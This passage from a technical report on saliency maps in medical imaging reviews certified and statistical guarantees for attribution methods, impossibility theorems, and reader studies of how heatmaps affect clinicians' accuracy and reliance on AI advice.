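| Drain covered | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
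| Word covered | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

In the middle column, the map correctly moved to the word, which the network now depends on. In the last column, the map moved even though the network still depends on the drain. A hospital can run this check on a product whose internal workings it can't inspect, although the usual doubts about fillers apply.

A developer with access to the network's internals can screen many films more quickly. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, compare the change in the explanation with the changes in the input, the model's output and its internal representation. Suppose that brightening the film changes the pixel values by 1% and the map by 60%. If the internal representation changes by 50%, the map has changed only 1.2 times as much as the representation, and the network is the likely cause. If the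 representation changes by 2%, the ratio is 30, and the attribution method is suspect. The ratio is only a guide, because a representation can change in ways that don't affect the output.

An unstable attribution method needs replacing, but if the network itself is unstable, the right response depends on what the explanation is for. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) argues that an explanation meant for debugging should include the erratic features, whereas one meant to help people understand the disease should include only features the model uses consistently for similar inputs. SmoothGrad's explanations are closer to the second kind. On the imagined film, its averaging might highlight the drain steadily and hide the switch to the word. That would suit a researcher looking for general patterns, but it would mislead an auditor, or a clinician who wanted to know what the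 network had used for her patient.

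## What can and cannot be proved about a saliency map

Averaging maps over noisy copies of an image, as SmoothGrad does, can also guarantee that part of the map holds under any change to the image up to a given size. Other proofs concern the model's prediction or the image, and some theorems establish limits on what a user can learn from attribution methods.

### Certifying a map pixel by pixel

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel separately. Their procedure works with any attribution method:

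1. Choose a share of the image, such as 10%. In every map, call the highest-scoring 10% of pixels important and the rest unimportant.
2. Make 100 copies of the image, and add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each pixel value.
3. Compute a map for every copy, and count how often each pixel is important.
4. Give a pixel the label "important" or "unimportant" if that label holds in more than a share $\tau$ of all possible noisy copies. Leave the other pixels unlabelled.

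The label then holds for every change to the image smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$ is the point below which a share $\tau$ of a standard normal distribution lies. With the paper's default settings, $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, the radius is $0.15 \times 0.674 \approx 0.10$.

The formula works because changing the image shifts the whole distribution of its noisy copies. With normally distributed noise, a shift of size $R$ can lower a share of 75% to 50% at worst, so the label keeps its majority. The paper slightly overstates this as a guarantee that the procedure would give the same label again. The share on the altered image might be only 60%, in which case the procedure would leave the pixel unlabelled, though it could not give it the opposite label.

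The software infers the share from 100 copies, with a permitted error risk of 0.1%. For a single pixel, at least 89 copies would have to agree. When Anani and colleagues raised $\tau$ to 0.95, they could not certify any pixels. Even agreement in all 100 copies would not be enough at that threshold, because a pixel with a true share of exactly 95% would produce it with a probability of $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$, which is above the permitted 0.001.

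The certified radius covers only tiny changes to an image. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If they run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps of brightness, a change of one step in every value has size $\sqrt{150{,}528}/255 \approx 1.5$, which is 15 times the radius. Two X-rays of the same patient would almost certainly differ by far more than the radius.

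The guarantee also applies to the vote over the noisy copies, not to the map of the original image. The noise is heavy, with a standard deviation of 38 brightness steps, so a hospital would have to display the vote. With RISE, one of the best methods in the tests, computing the vote for one image takes 100 maps of 6,000 network evaluations each, or 600,000 evaluations.

A certified map can still be meaningless. Anani and colleagues tested 12 methods on 100 photographs. On one network, the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation, computed at the last layer, had some of the highest shares of certified pixels because their maps were an almost constant grid pattern. When the researchers arranged four photographs of different classes in a square, these maps located the right photograph no better than chance. RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation had the best balance of certified pixels,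 localization and deletion scores. Integrated Gradients, computed at the pixels, had almost no certified pixels.

The share of certified pixels can also mislead because it includes pixels certified as unimportant. If the important 5% of pixels vary but stay within the same tenth of the image, the procedure can certify the other 90% as unimportant without certifying any pixel as important.

Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, instead guarantee a minimum similarity between an image's whole smoothed map and that of any slightly altered version of the image. They use cosine similarity, which can stay high even when a small part of the map changes. A guaranteed similarity of 0.9 would still allow a region with 19% of the map's squared saliency to disappear, since $\sqrt{1-0.19} = 0.9$, and that region could cover the only small nodule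 on the film.

### Whether the prediction survives added evidence

In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) change the explanation, not the image. They keep the patches with the highest scores, blank out the rest, and record the prediction. They then restore a few of the blanked patches and check whether the prediction changes. In one example, a network recognized a sea turtle from the patches that LIME selected, but predicted a coral reef when three more patches were visible.

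Their stability rate is the share of all ways to restore up to $r$ patches that leave the prediction unchanged. With 196 patches, of which the explanation keeps 49, there are about $10^{15}$ ways to restore up to ten of the others. Nobody can check them all, but a random sample can estimate the rate. To be within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with probability $1-\delta$, the sample needs

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

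additions. For a margin of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, that is 738 evaluations of the network, regardless of the size of the image.

The guarantee applies to the unmodified network. An earlier method, MuS, could certify only a version of the network that averages its predictions over randomly masked images. With a quarter of the patches visible in each masked image, the MuS guarantee covered at most two added patches, and the averaged network was less accurate than the original.

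Jin, Xue and colleagues also describe a way to certify "hard" stability, under which no addition changes the prediction. If 299 random additions all preserve the prediction, then with 95% confidence fewer than 1% of all additions change it. This result covers most additions but not all of them, since 1% of $10^{15}$ possible additions is still ten trillion.

On 2,000 photographs, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than gradient-based methods, and all of them did better than random patches. But a high rate doesn't show that the patches explain the original prediction, because the definition compares the partly blanked images only with each other. Suppose a network detects pneumonia on a full chest X-ray but predicts "normal" when given only a few patches of the shoulder. If it still predicts "normal" as patches are added back, those shoulder patches have a stability rate of 100%. A vendor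 also has to show that the selected patches alone give the same prediction as the full image. The usual doubts about blanked patches apply to both checks.

### Proving that some pixels are enough

A stronger kind of proof shows that fixing a set of pixels keeps the prediction the same for every value of the other pixels within a chosen range. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) calls such a set a sufficient explanation. The set is minimal if removing any one pixel would break this guarantee.

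*VeriX* (2022) finds such sets with a verifier, a program that either proves a statement about a network or finds a counterexample. The search starts with all pixels fixed and frees them one at a time. After freeing each pixel, it checks whether any permitted change to the free pixels could alter the prediction. If so, it fixes that pixel again; otherwise the pixel stays free. This takes one check per pixel, or 50,176 checks for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

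The order in which the search frees features affects which set it returns. Suppose a model detects a disease when $2a + b + c \ge 2$, where each letter is 1 if a sign is present and 0 if not, and a patient has all three signs. Sign $a$ is enough by itself, and so are $b$ and $c$ together. A search that frees $a$ first ends with $b$ and $c$, while one that frees $b$ first ends with $a$. Both sets are minimal, and a clinician who saw only one would not know about the other. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) distinguishes such minimal sets from the smallest possible set, which here is $a$ alone.

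How much of the image an explanation marks also depends on the permitted range of changes. If no change within the range can alter the prediction, the empty set is sufficient and the explanation marks nothing. If the range includes every brightness from black to white, proving sufficiency may require marking most of the image.

These proofs do not yet scale to the largest networks. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) notes that each check can take exponential time in the worst case. Its faster search produces meaningful explanations for networks with hundreds of thousands of activations, the units that apply a function such as ReLU. But a single layer with 96 filters, each applied at 110 by 110 positions, has more than a million. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that on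 networks with 200 neurons per layer, VeriX failed on most image tasks but did well on medical datasets.

There are two main ways to reduce the computation. One is for VeriX to use a quicker verifier that sometimes fails to prove true statements, which gives sets that are still sufficient but larger than necessary. The other is to build a network whose structure makes the search easier. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) does this for networks that add up the effects of small groups of features, and reduces the number of checks from exponential to linear. It also proves that finding the smallest sufficient set remains extremely hard even for these simpler networks, and states that current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art networks.

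### Significance tests for a highlighted region

A statistician might instead test whether a highlighted region differs from healthy tissue by more than chance. An ordinary test goes wrong here because the network chose the region after seeing the image. Suppose a method highlights any spot whose brightness is more than 2 standard deviations above normal, and it highlights one at 2.1. The ordinary p-value, the chance of a value this high in healthy tissue, is 0.018, which looks significant. But every highlighted spot is above 2, so the right comparison is with other highlighted spots:

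$$P(Z > 2.1 \mid Z > 2) = \frac{0.0179}{0.0228} \approx 0.79$$

In healthy tissue, 79% of highlighted spots would be at least this bright. A spot at 4 standard deviations would still be significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.001.

Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, worked out this correction, called selective inference, for convolutional networks. They compare the average brightness of the highlighted region with that of the same region in a healthy person's scan. They calculate the corrected p-value using only variations of the data that would have led the network to highlight that region. For one brain scan without a tumour, the ordinary p-value was 0.00 and the corrected one was 0.43. For a scan with a tumour, the corrected p-value was 0.0002.

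The test assumes that each image is a true signal plus normally distributed noise of known size. Its null hypothesis is that the average signal in the region is exactly the same in both people, which is unlikely even for two healthy brains. A significant result might therefore reflect ordinary differences in anatomy. Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem for microscope slides in *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference*. They compare each high-attention patch with a similar patch of normal tissue, and correct for having selected both. The false-alarm rate stayed at its intended level on synthetic data and handwritten digits. For real slides, they claim only that the method can be applied in practice.

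*Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer* (2024) presents a related test, which compares the region highlighted by attention with the rest of the same image. *Bounded P-values in Parametric Programming-based Selective Inference* (2023) does the same for methods such as Grad-CAM. On a chest X-ray, this comparison would often be significant even for a healthy patient, because a region inside the lung is darker than most of the film.

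None of these tests checks whether the network used the region. If a method highlighted a tumour that had no effect on the output, the p-value would still be very small.

### Limiting the share of false discoveries

Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, do test the model. They replace a region with a plausible alternative, drawn by a network trained to fill gaps in images, and test whether the model's output differs from what it would be with such replacements. Since they test many regions, they control the false discovery rate, the expected share of the reported regions that are not important:

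$$\text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{unimportant regions reported}}{\max(1,\ \text{regions reported})}\right]$$

At a rate of 10%, a report of 20 regions would contain about two false ones on average over many uses, but all the regions reported for one patient could be false. Miwa and colleagues add that an image with $n$ pixels has $2^n$ possible regions, so the test has to start from a short list drawn up by a person or an object detector. If the list is drawn up after looking at the image, the selection bias returns.

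Some methods estimate the false discovery rate without knowing which features are unimportant. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures* (2026) gives each feature a score that is about as likely to be positive as negative if the feature is unimportant. The number of scores below $-t$ estimates how many unimportant features scored above $t$. With 40 features above $t$ and 4 below $-t$, the estimated share of false discoveries is 10%. *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs* (2023) controls the same rate for concepts that people can name. This might suit a developer looking for patterns across a dataset better than a clinician reading one image.

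### Attributions that do no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit for methods that are both complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

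The argument is easiest to see with one feature. A lender's model predicts the chance of approval from the length of an applicant's credit history. The applicant has 10 years, and the baseline is 0. Four models might give these chances:

| Years of history | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 10 (the applicant) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
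| 11 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Attribution | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

Completeness requires the attribution to equal the model's output for 10 years minus its output for 0 years. Models A, B and C therefore all get an attribution of 0.6, though another year would help the applicant under A, harm her under B and make no difference under C. Models A and D behave identically near 10 years but get different attributions. A flexible model can produce any attribution, whatever it does near the applicant, because its output can change by any amount between the baseline and the applicant. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

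The theorem covers any rule that uses only the attribution to decide which of two behaviors a model has near a given input. If the rule detects the first behavior 80% of the time in every model that has it, then it also reports that behavior at least 80% of the time in some models that have the second. In the worst case, the rule is therefore no better than ignoring the attribution and reporting the first behavior at random 80% of the time.

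The theorem requires two conditions. The baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as a black image normally does. The set of possible models must include functions that bend freely outside that neighbourhood. Moderately sized neural networks meet this second condition, but linear models do not. The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, which isn't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes.

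This is a worst-case result. A particular trained network might be well behaved, but a user cannot tell that from the attribution. The researchers therefore also trained networks on eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could predict if the output would rise with a feature, and if it was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. However, the image experiments treated single pixels as features and used small pictures of digits, clothing and everyday objects, so they provide little evidence about whether a bright patch of many pixels on a medical image affects the model's output.

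### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues also show how a user can get a reliable answer, which is to define the question precisely and then run the model repeatedly. Suppose a feature can vary by up to $\delta$, the user wants to detect any change in the output of at least $\varepsilon$, and the output can change at most $L$ times as fast as the feature. By their formula, $n$ random trials never raise a false alarm and detect a sensitive model with probability

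$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $L = 1$, five trials give $1 - 0.6^5 \approx 0.92$. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For a watermark of ten pixels, a detection rate above 90% is estimated to require about 20,000 trials.

A hospital would find it hard to obtain this guarantee for a real product because it requires $L$, which Jin, Xue and colleagues describe as often intractable to compute. The hospital can much more easily test whether replacing one particular watermark with plain background changes the output for one film. This test requires only two runs of the model and no value for $L$, but its result holds only for that replacement in that film.

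### Rankings of correlated features

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) claim in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. By "stable" they mean unchanged after the model is retrained, which is close to self-consistency, rather than unchanged when the image changes. By "complete" they mean that every feature has a place in the ranking, which is different from Bilodeau's completeness.

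The earlier example of two electrocardiogram networks that measure the same spike in different leads illustrates their main argument. Faithful feature rankings for the two networks must differ, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. A ranking can therefore be both faithful and stable only if it places neither feature above the other. The preprint recommends averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. In its survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings.

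The work is a preprint by three independent researchers, and its broader claims need outside review. The proof checker Lean has verified that 305 of its theorems and lemmas follow from the stated assumptions, but this doesn't show that the assumptions describe real networks. The preprint misdescribes the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, and the theorem concerns what follows when a method has both.

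The short argument holds on its own if retraining produces models that rank the correlated features in opposite orders. For images, the result matters little when those features are neighbouring pixels, because giving them equal importance still marks the same place. It matters more when the same information appears in two places, such as two leads of an electrocardiogram. Averaging over 25 models, as recommended, could hide from an auditor what the model on sale relies on.

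### Guarantees about stability and about meaning

The imagined pneumothorax film separates the guarantees that concern a map's stability from those that concern its meaning. The network relies on the chest drain, but suppose a map highlights only the rim of air. Most of the guarantees could still hold for this misleading map:

| Guarantee | What it concerns | Could it hold for the misleading map? |
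|---|---|---|
| Certified pixels, or certified similarity of the whole map | Stability of the map | Yes |
| Corrected significance test | Content of the image | Yes, if the air looks different from the reference |
| Stability rate | Stability of the prediction as patches return | Yes, if few of the restored sets include the drain |
| Controlled false discovery rate, with replaced regions | What the model responds to | Only as one of the permitted false discoveries |
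| Proof of sufficient pixels | What the model responds to | No, if the permitted range allows the drain to vanish |

Only the last two concern whether the map is faithful to the network. Both could hold for a map that marks the chest drain, and such a map would be useful to an auditor. A clinician looking for signs of pneumothorax would also need evidence from patients, because no proof about the network can show whether a feature it uses is a sign of the disease.

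## How saliency maps change readers' decisions

A saliency map that passes every technical test can still fail to improve care, because its effect depends on what the clinician does after seeing it. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) includes a case in which a model wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs on a chest X-ray. Expert radiologists had rated the model's explanations as largely correct, and the explanations misled participants into agreeing with the wrong diagnosis. A perfectly faithful map can do the same harm if the model misinterpreted a real shadow.

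A map can also be accurate but useless, for instance when it marks a nodule the radiologist has already seen. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment in which people judged the sentiment of texts with help from a model. The explanations contained little that participants had not already taken into account, which helps explain why the participants' accuracy barely improved. The paper recommends first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what they miss.

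### Isolating the effect of the map

A reader study measures how clinicians' decisions change when they see a model's output or explanation. To isolate the effect of a map, it needs three arms: no model, the prediction alone, and the prediction with the map. Each arm must include cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong. An invented study might find these rates of correct diagnosis:

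| | No model | Prediction alone | Prediction with map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 80% | 90% | 94% |
| Model wrong | 70% | 50% | 40% |
| All cases, if the model is wrong on 10% | 79% | 86% | 88.6% |
| All cases, if the model is wrong on 30% | 77% | 78% | 77.8% |

The map's effect is the difference between the last two columns, which is 2.6 percentage points when the model's error rate is 10%. If a study left out the middle arm, the whole rise from 79% to 88.6% would appear to come from the map, although most of it came from the prediction. When the error rate is 30%, the map slightly lowers accuracy, even though readers respond to it in exactly the same way. An overall accuracy figure therefore applies only to models that are wrong about as often as the one in the study.

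Reading order also matters. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists assessed 912 CT images first without Grad-CAM heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. But they were seeing the images for the second time, which could explain part of both gains. Varying the order of the conditions between readers, or using different images in each condition, would avoid this problem.

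A fourth arm with false explanations can show whether a map's content matters. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the explanations for ten cases without telling the physicians. A study of radiographs could show each reader a map from another patient's image. If the false maps helped as much as the real ones, the benefit would come from seeing a heatmap, not from what it revealed about the model.

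### Accuracy

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging models. Most of the studies used saliency maps or similar methods. The review counts how many found a benefit, but does not pool the sizes of the effects. These are its counts for studies that measured an outcome explicitly:

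| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions or accuracy | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety, including acceptance of wrong predictions | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The count for accuracy probably overstates what explanations contribute. In one of the studies counted as positive, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans in three successive conditions. They were 82.5% accurate without the model, 87.7% with its prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The prediction accounts for 5.2 of the 6 percentage points gained, and the remaining 0.8 was not statistically significant. A hospital that already shows its surgeons the prediction would have little reason to expect that adding the map would improve their accuracy.

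The review found only one study that tested explanations in real time during patient care. In that study, 45 emergency physicians saw a model's predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps and did not change their diagnoses, although the model was highly accurate. This result reflects the combined effect of the predictions and heatmaps. It suggests that physicians who know the patient and have other information may give both less weight than participants in an online experiment do.

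The best result in favour of explanations comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Those who saw an explained prediction had a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those who saw only the prediction. The difference was 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). Both groups had a disease detection rate of 90.4%. If that rate is the share of diseased films they identified, the whole gain came from healthy films, because balanced accuracy is the average of the two shares:

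$$2 \times 79.1 - 90.4 = 67.8 \qquad 2 \times 83.8 - 90.4 = 77.2$$

The radiologists with explanations would then have cleared 77.2% of the healthy films, up from 67.8%. Fewer false alarms spare patients unnecessary scans, but the explanations did not help the radiologists find more lesions.

Results with other kinds of explanation are just as uneven. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a 2025 scoping review, found 13 studies that tested whether explanations changed clinicians' performance. Performance improved in five, stayed the same in six and got worse in two.

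An early study that raised hopes for heatmaps, by Sayres and colleagues (2019), tested whether Integrated Gradients heatmaps helped doctors grade retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. According to *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, doctors who had the model's predictions and heatmaps graded more accurately than unassisted doctors or "the model predictions alone". That phrase may mean the model working without a doctor, and if so, the comparison does not show what the heatmaps added. Assistance also made the doctors less accurate on patients without the disease.

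### When the prediction is wrong

Wrong predictions can do great harm even without a saliency map. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. Developers often present saliency maps as a safeguard against this overreliance.

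Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested that safeguard in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They recruited 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states and randomly assigned 231 to see a model's predictions alone and 226 to see predictions with image explanations. Participants read written cases of acute respiratory failure, each with a chest radiograph, and estimated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They saw two cases without a model, then three with predictions from a sound model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one.

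| | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% (68.3% to 77.8%) | |
| Sound model, prediction alone | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Sound model, with explanation | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model, prediction alone | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model, with explanation | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The accuracies in the last four rows are the baseline plus the reported changes. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, almost four times as much as the sound model raised it. Explanations recovered 2.3 points of that loss, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have recovered more than half of the loss or made it worse. The interval rules out a full recovery. For a 2.3-point gain to reach statistical significance, the interval would have to be less than half as wide, which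 would take about 2,100 clinicians.

The study isolates the effect of the explanations well because it randomly assigned which clinicians saw them. Its estimate of the model's effect is less secure because the baseline comes from the same clinicians' answers to two other cases, and practice or differences in difficulty could have affected it.

Kayser and colleagues found that a map's effect depends on whether its medical content and the model's prediction are correct. They asked 85 doctors and medical students, none of them specialist radiologists, to judge 80 chest X-rays each. The model was right on 70% of the X-rays. For each set of 20, participants saw the prediction either alone or with a Grad-CAM map, a written explanation, or both. Three radiologists had rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained.

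Averaged over all cases, readers' accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But compared with no explanation, maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points when a good map accompanied a wrong prediction or a poor map accompanied a correct one. When the prediction was wrong, a poor map could help readers notice the error.

Making heatmaps highlight real abnormalities may therefore make a model's errors harder to catch. If a developer improves the maps without improving the predictions, more of the wrong predictions will come with convincing maps. Maps that look convincing only when the prediction is right would help readers more, but the earlier studies of maps as a test for errors showed that few methods come close to this.

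### Why more trust is not enough

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, of which 90 are right, and clinicians accept 80% of both the right and the wrong ones. They accept 72 right predictions and 8 wrong ones. A persuasive saliency map raises acceptance to 90% in both groups, so they now accept 81 right predictions and 9 wrong ones. Trust has risen, and accuracy may have risen too, but the clinicians catch one error instead of two. The hospital could get the same result without a map by telling them to accept more predictions. A map that helped them judge predictions would raise acceptance of the right ones and lower acceptance of the wrong ones.

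More trust can be useful if clinicians are rejecting good advice, but a trust questionnaire cannot show whether the added trust is in correct predictions. The 2026 version of the scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports that individual clinicians often could not reliably tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Explanations often raised trust in accurate systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, but they occasionally made clinicians accept more incorrect advice.

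Participants in Kayser and colleagues' study liked written explanations best and saliency maps least. They thought the model with maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both had the same accuracy. But when the model's prediction was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text than with maps. A vendor who chose explanations by satisfaction survey would therefore have chosen text, which led to more missed errors.

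There is also much less evidence on catching errors than on trust. Only six studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review tested safety explicitly. In one, clinicians followed the model in 86% of the cases researchers had deliberately misclassified. In another, explanations raised clinicians' confidence in both correct and incorrect predictions.

Clinicians may trust a model partly because it agrees with what they already think. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* compared the features that clinicians and a model gave as reasons for the same diagnosis. Clinicians trusted the model slightly more when the reasons overlapped (correlation 0.087). This overlap is a form of plausibility, and it would raise trust just as much if the explanation were unfaithful.

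#### Boxes or example films

The type of explanation can affect clinicians without their noticing. A randomized online experiment in 2022 included 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each physician read eight chest radiograph cases with simulated AI advice, which was wrong in two of the cases. One group saw boxes around the regions that had supposedly informed the advice, and the other saw a typical radiograph of the suggested diagnosis for comparison.

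| | Boxes | Example films |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis, advice right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnosis, advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time on the advice, advice right | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time on the advice, advice wrong | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Boxes led to significantly better diagnoses when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the difference was small and could be due to chance, and only a quarter of the readings had wrong advice. The two groups of physicians did not differ significantly in how useful they rated the advice, although their accuracy did.

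The researchers also measured "simple trust", meaning how quickly physicians aligned their diagnosis with the advice. Simple trust was higher with boxes whether the advice was right or wrong, which the researchers interpret as a possible risk of overreliance. Because the measure divides agreement by time, part of the increase may reflect faster reading rather than more agreement.

These results do not transfer directly to saliency maps. Radiologists drew the boxes to imitate a high-performing system, so the boxes were probably cleaner than a real heatmap. Every group also received an explanation, so the experiment shows that boxes can be better than example films, but not whether they are better than the advice alone.

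### Time

Maps usually take time to read. Kayser and colleagues' participants took 36.0 seconds per film with the prediction alone, 39.6 with a map, and 43.1 with a map and text. The map's extra 3.6 seconds per film adds six minutes to a list of 100, which a radiology department might accept if the maps improved decisions. The delay may also shrink with practice. In the study by Sayres and colleagues, assistance slowed doctors at first, but they graded faster as they gained experience.

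A saliency map may save a reader time because it helps her find the lesion or because she trusts it and stops looking, so faster reading is not necessarily a benefit. To distinguish these cases, a study has to report reading time separately for correct and incorrect predictions, along with the share of errors that readers caught. In the experiment with boxes, physicians spent hardly any more time on wrong advice than on correct advice and accepted most of the wrong advice.

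### How far the experiments apply to practice

Most of these studies used selected cases on a screen, where a wrong answer harmed nobody. The participants could not examine the patient or ask a colleague, which may have made them rely more on the model. But clinicians at work may be more tired and hurried than the participants, which could increase overreliance. Studies, including those in hospitals, should also measure what happens after the diagnosis. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, for example, doctors reported before and after seeing the model's annotation whether they would order a chest CT.

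It is difficult to choose how many wrong predictions a study should include. Half of the predictions in the study by Jabbour and colleagues came from a biased model, and 30% of the predictions in Kayser's study were wrong. Readers who see so many errors may become suspicious, whereas readers using a product that is wrong on 2% of films may stop checking. But at that rate, a reader would see only about two errors in 100 films, so a realistic study would need very many readings to measure how often readers catch them.

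Measured over-reliance also depends on which labels count as correct. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) measured over-reliance in a study with 50 images from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a research collection. Judged by the original labels, participants over-relied on the model in 15.6% of trials. The rate fell to 11.4% after the researchers removed 23 ambiguous images, and to 7.8% when they also replaced the original labels for the remaining 27 with those of independent radiologists. Ambiguous cases and the choice of labels therefore accounted for half of the apparent over-reliance. The model made no false alarms on the remaining 27 images, so they could not be used to test whether readers would accept one.

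Many studies are too small to establish how saliency maps change readers' decisions. The median study in Ud Din and colleagues' review had 10 clinicians, and the reviewers rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias, partly because of their small size.

### Training and better explanations

Some of the disappointing results may have occurred because readers did not know how to use the maps. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of participants in Jabbour and colleagues' study did not know that models could be systematically biased. People who do not expect a bias have little reason to look for one in a heatmap. Jabbour and colleagues suggested that more training and experience might help, and that text might explain a model better than images. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, even specialist participants confused the terms, using "saliency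 map" and the name of a second kind of explanation interchangeably.

Training for readers could include a rule for when to distrust a prediction. In *Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning*, researchers told radiologists that predictions from ultrasound images might be unreliable if the heatmap focused beyond the tumour's edges or was mostly blue. One senior radiologist's accuracy rose from 90.2% to 90.8% with the model's help, but this does not show whether the rule contributed. Such a rule can work only if wrong predictions tend to produce different maps from correct ones.

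There is some evidence that better explanations help. Kayser and colleagues found that when explanation quality matched the correctness of the prediction, accuracy was 4.5 points higher with a map and text than with a map alone. In Ud Din and colleagues' review, the two studies with positive safety results both used explanations designed to discourage automatic acceptance, one of them by presenting contrasting arguments. But more detail does not necessarily help. In a study of 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, adding more explanation made the system harder to understand and lowered diagnostic accuracy, with no effect on trust.

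Explanations also differ in which errors they reveal. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of how readers judge the spread of cancer, one type of explanation let readers check individual lesions but not the reasoning behind the overall stage. Surgeons interviewed for *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* complained that saliency maps showed which parts of the image influenced the model's output but not how confident the model was.

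A fair test of training would randomly assign readers to receive training or not, and separately to see predictions with or without maps. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* used a similar design for lung nodules, pairing each of two kinds of introductory tutorial with both explained and unexplained output. If training made the maps useful, trained readers would catch more errors with maps than without them, and would not reject more correct predictions. A general warning about AI errors might also help readers catch more of them, but it would do so whether or not they saw maps, so that improvement would not be due to the maps.

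## Legal requirements in medicine, credit and aviation

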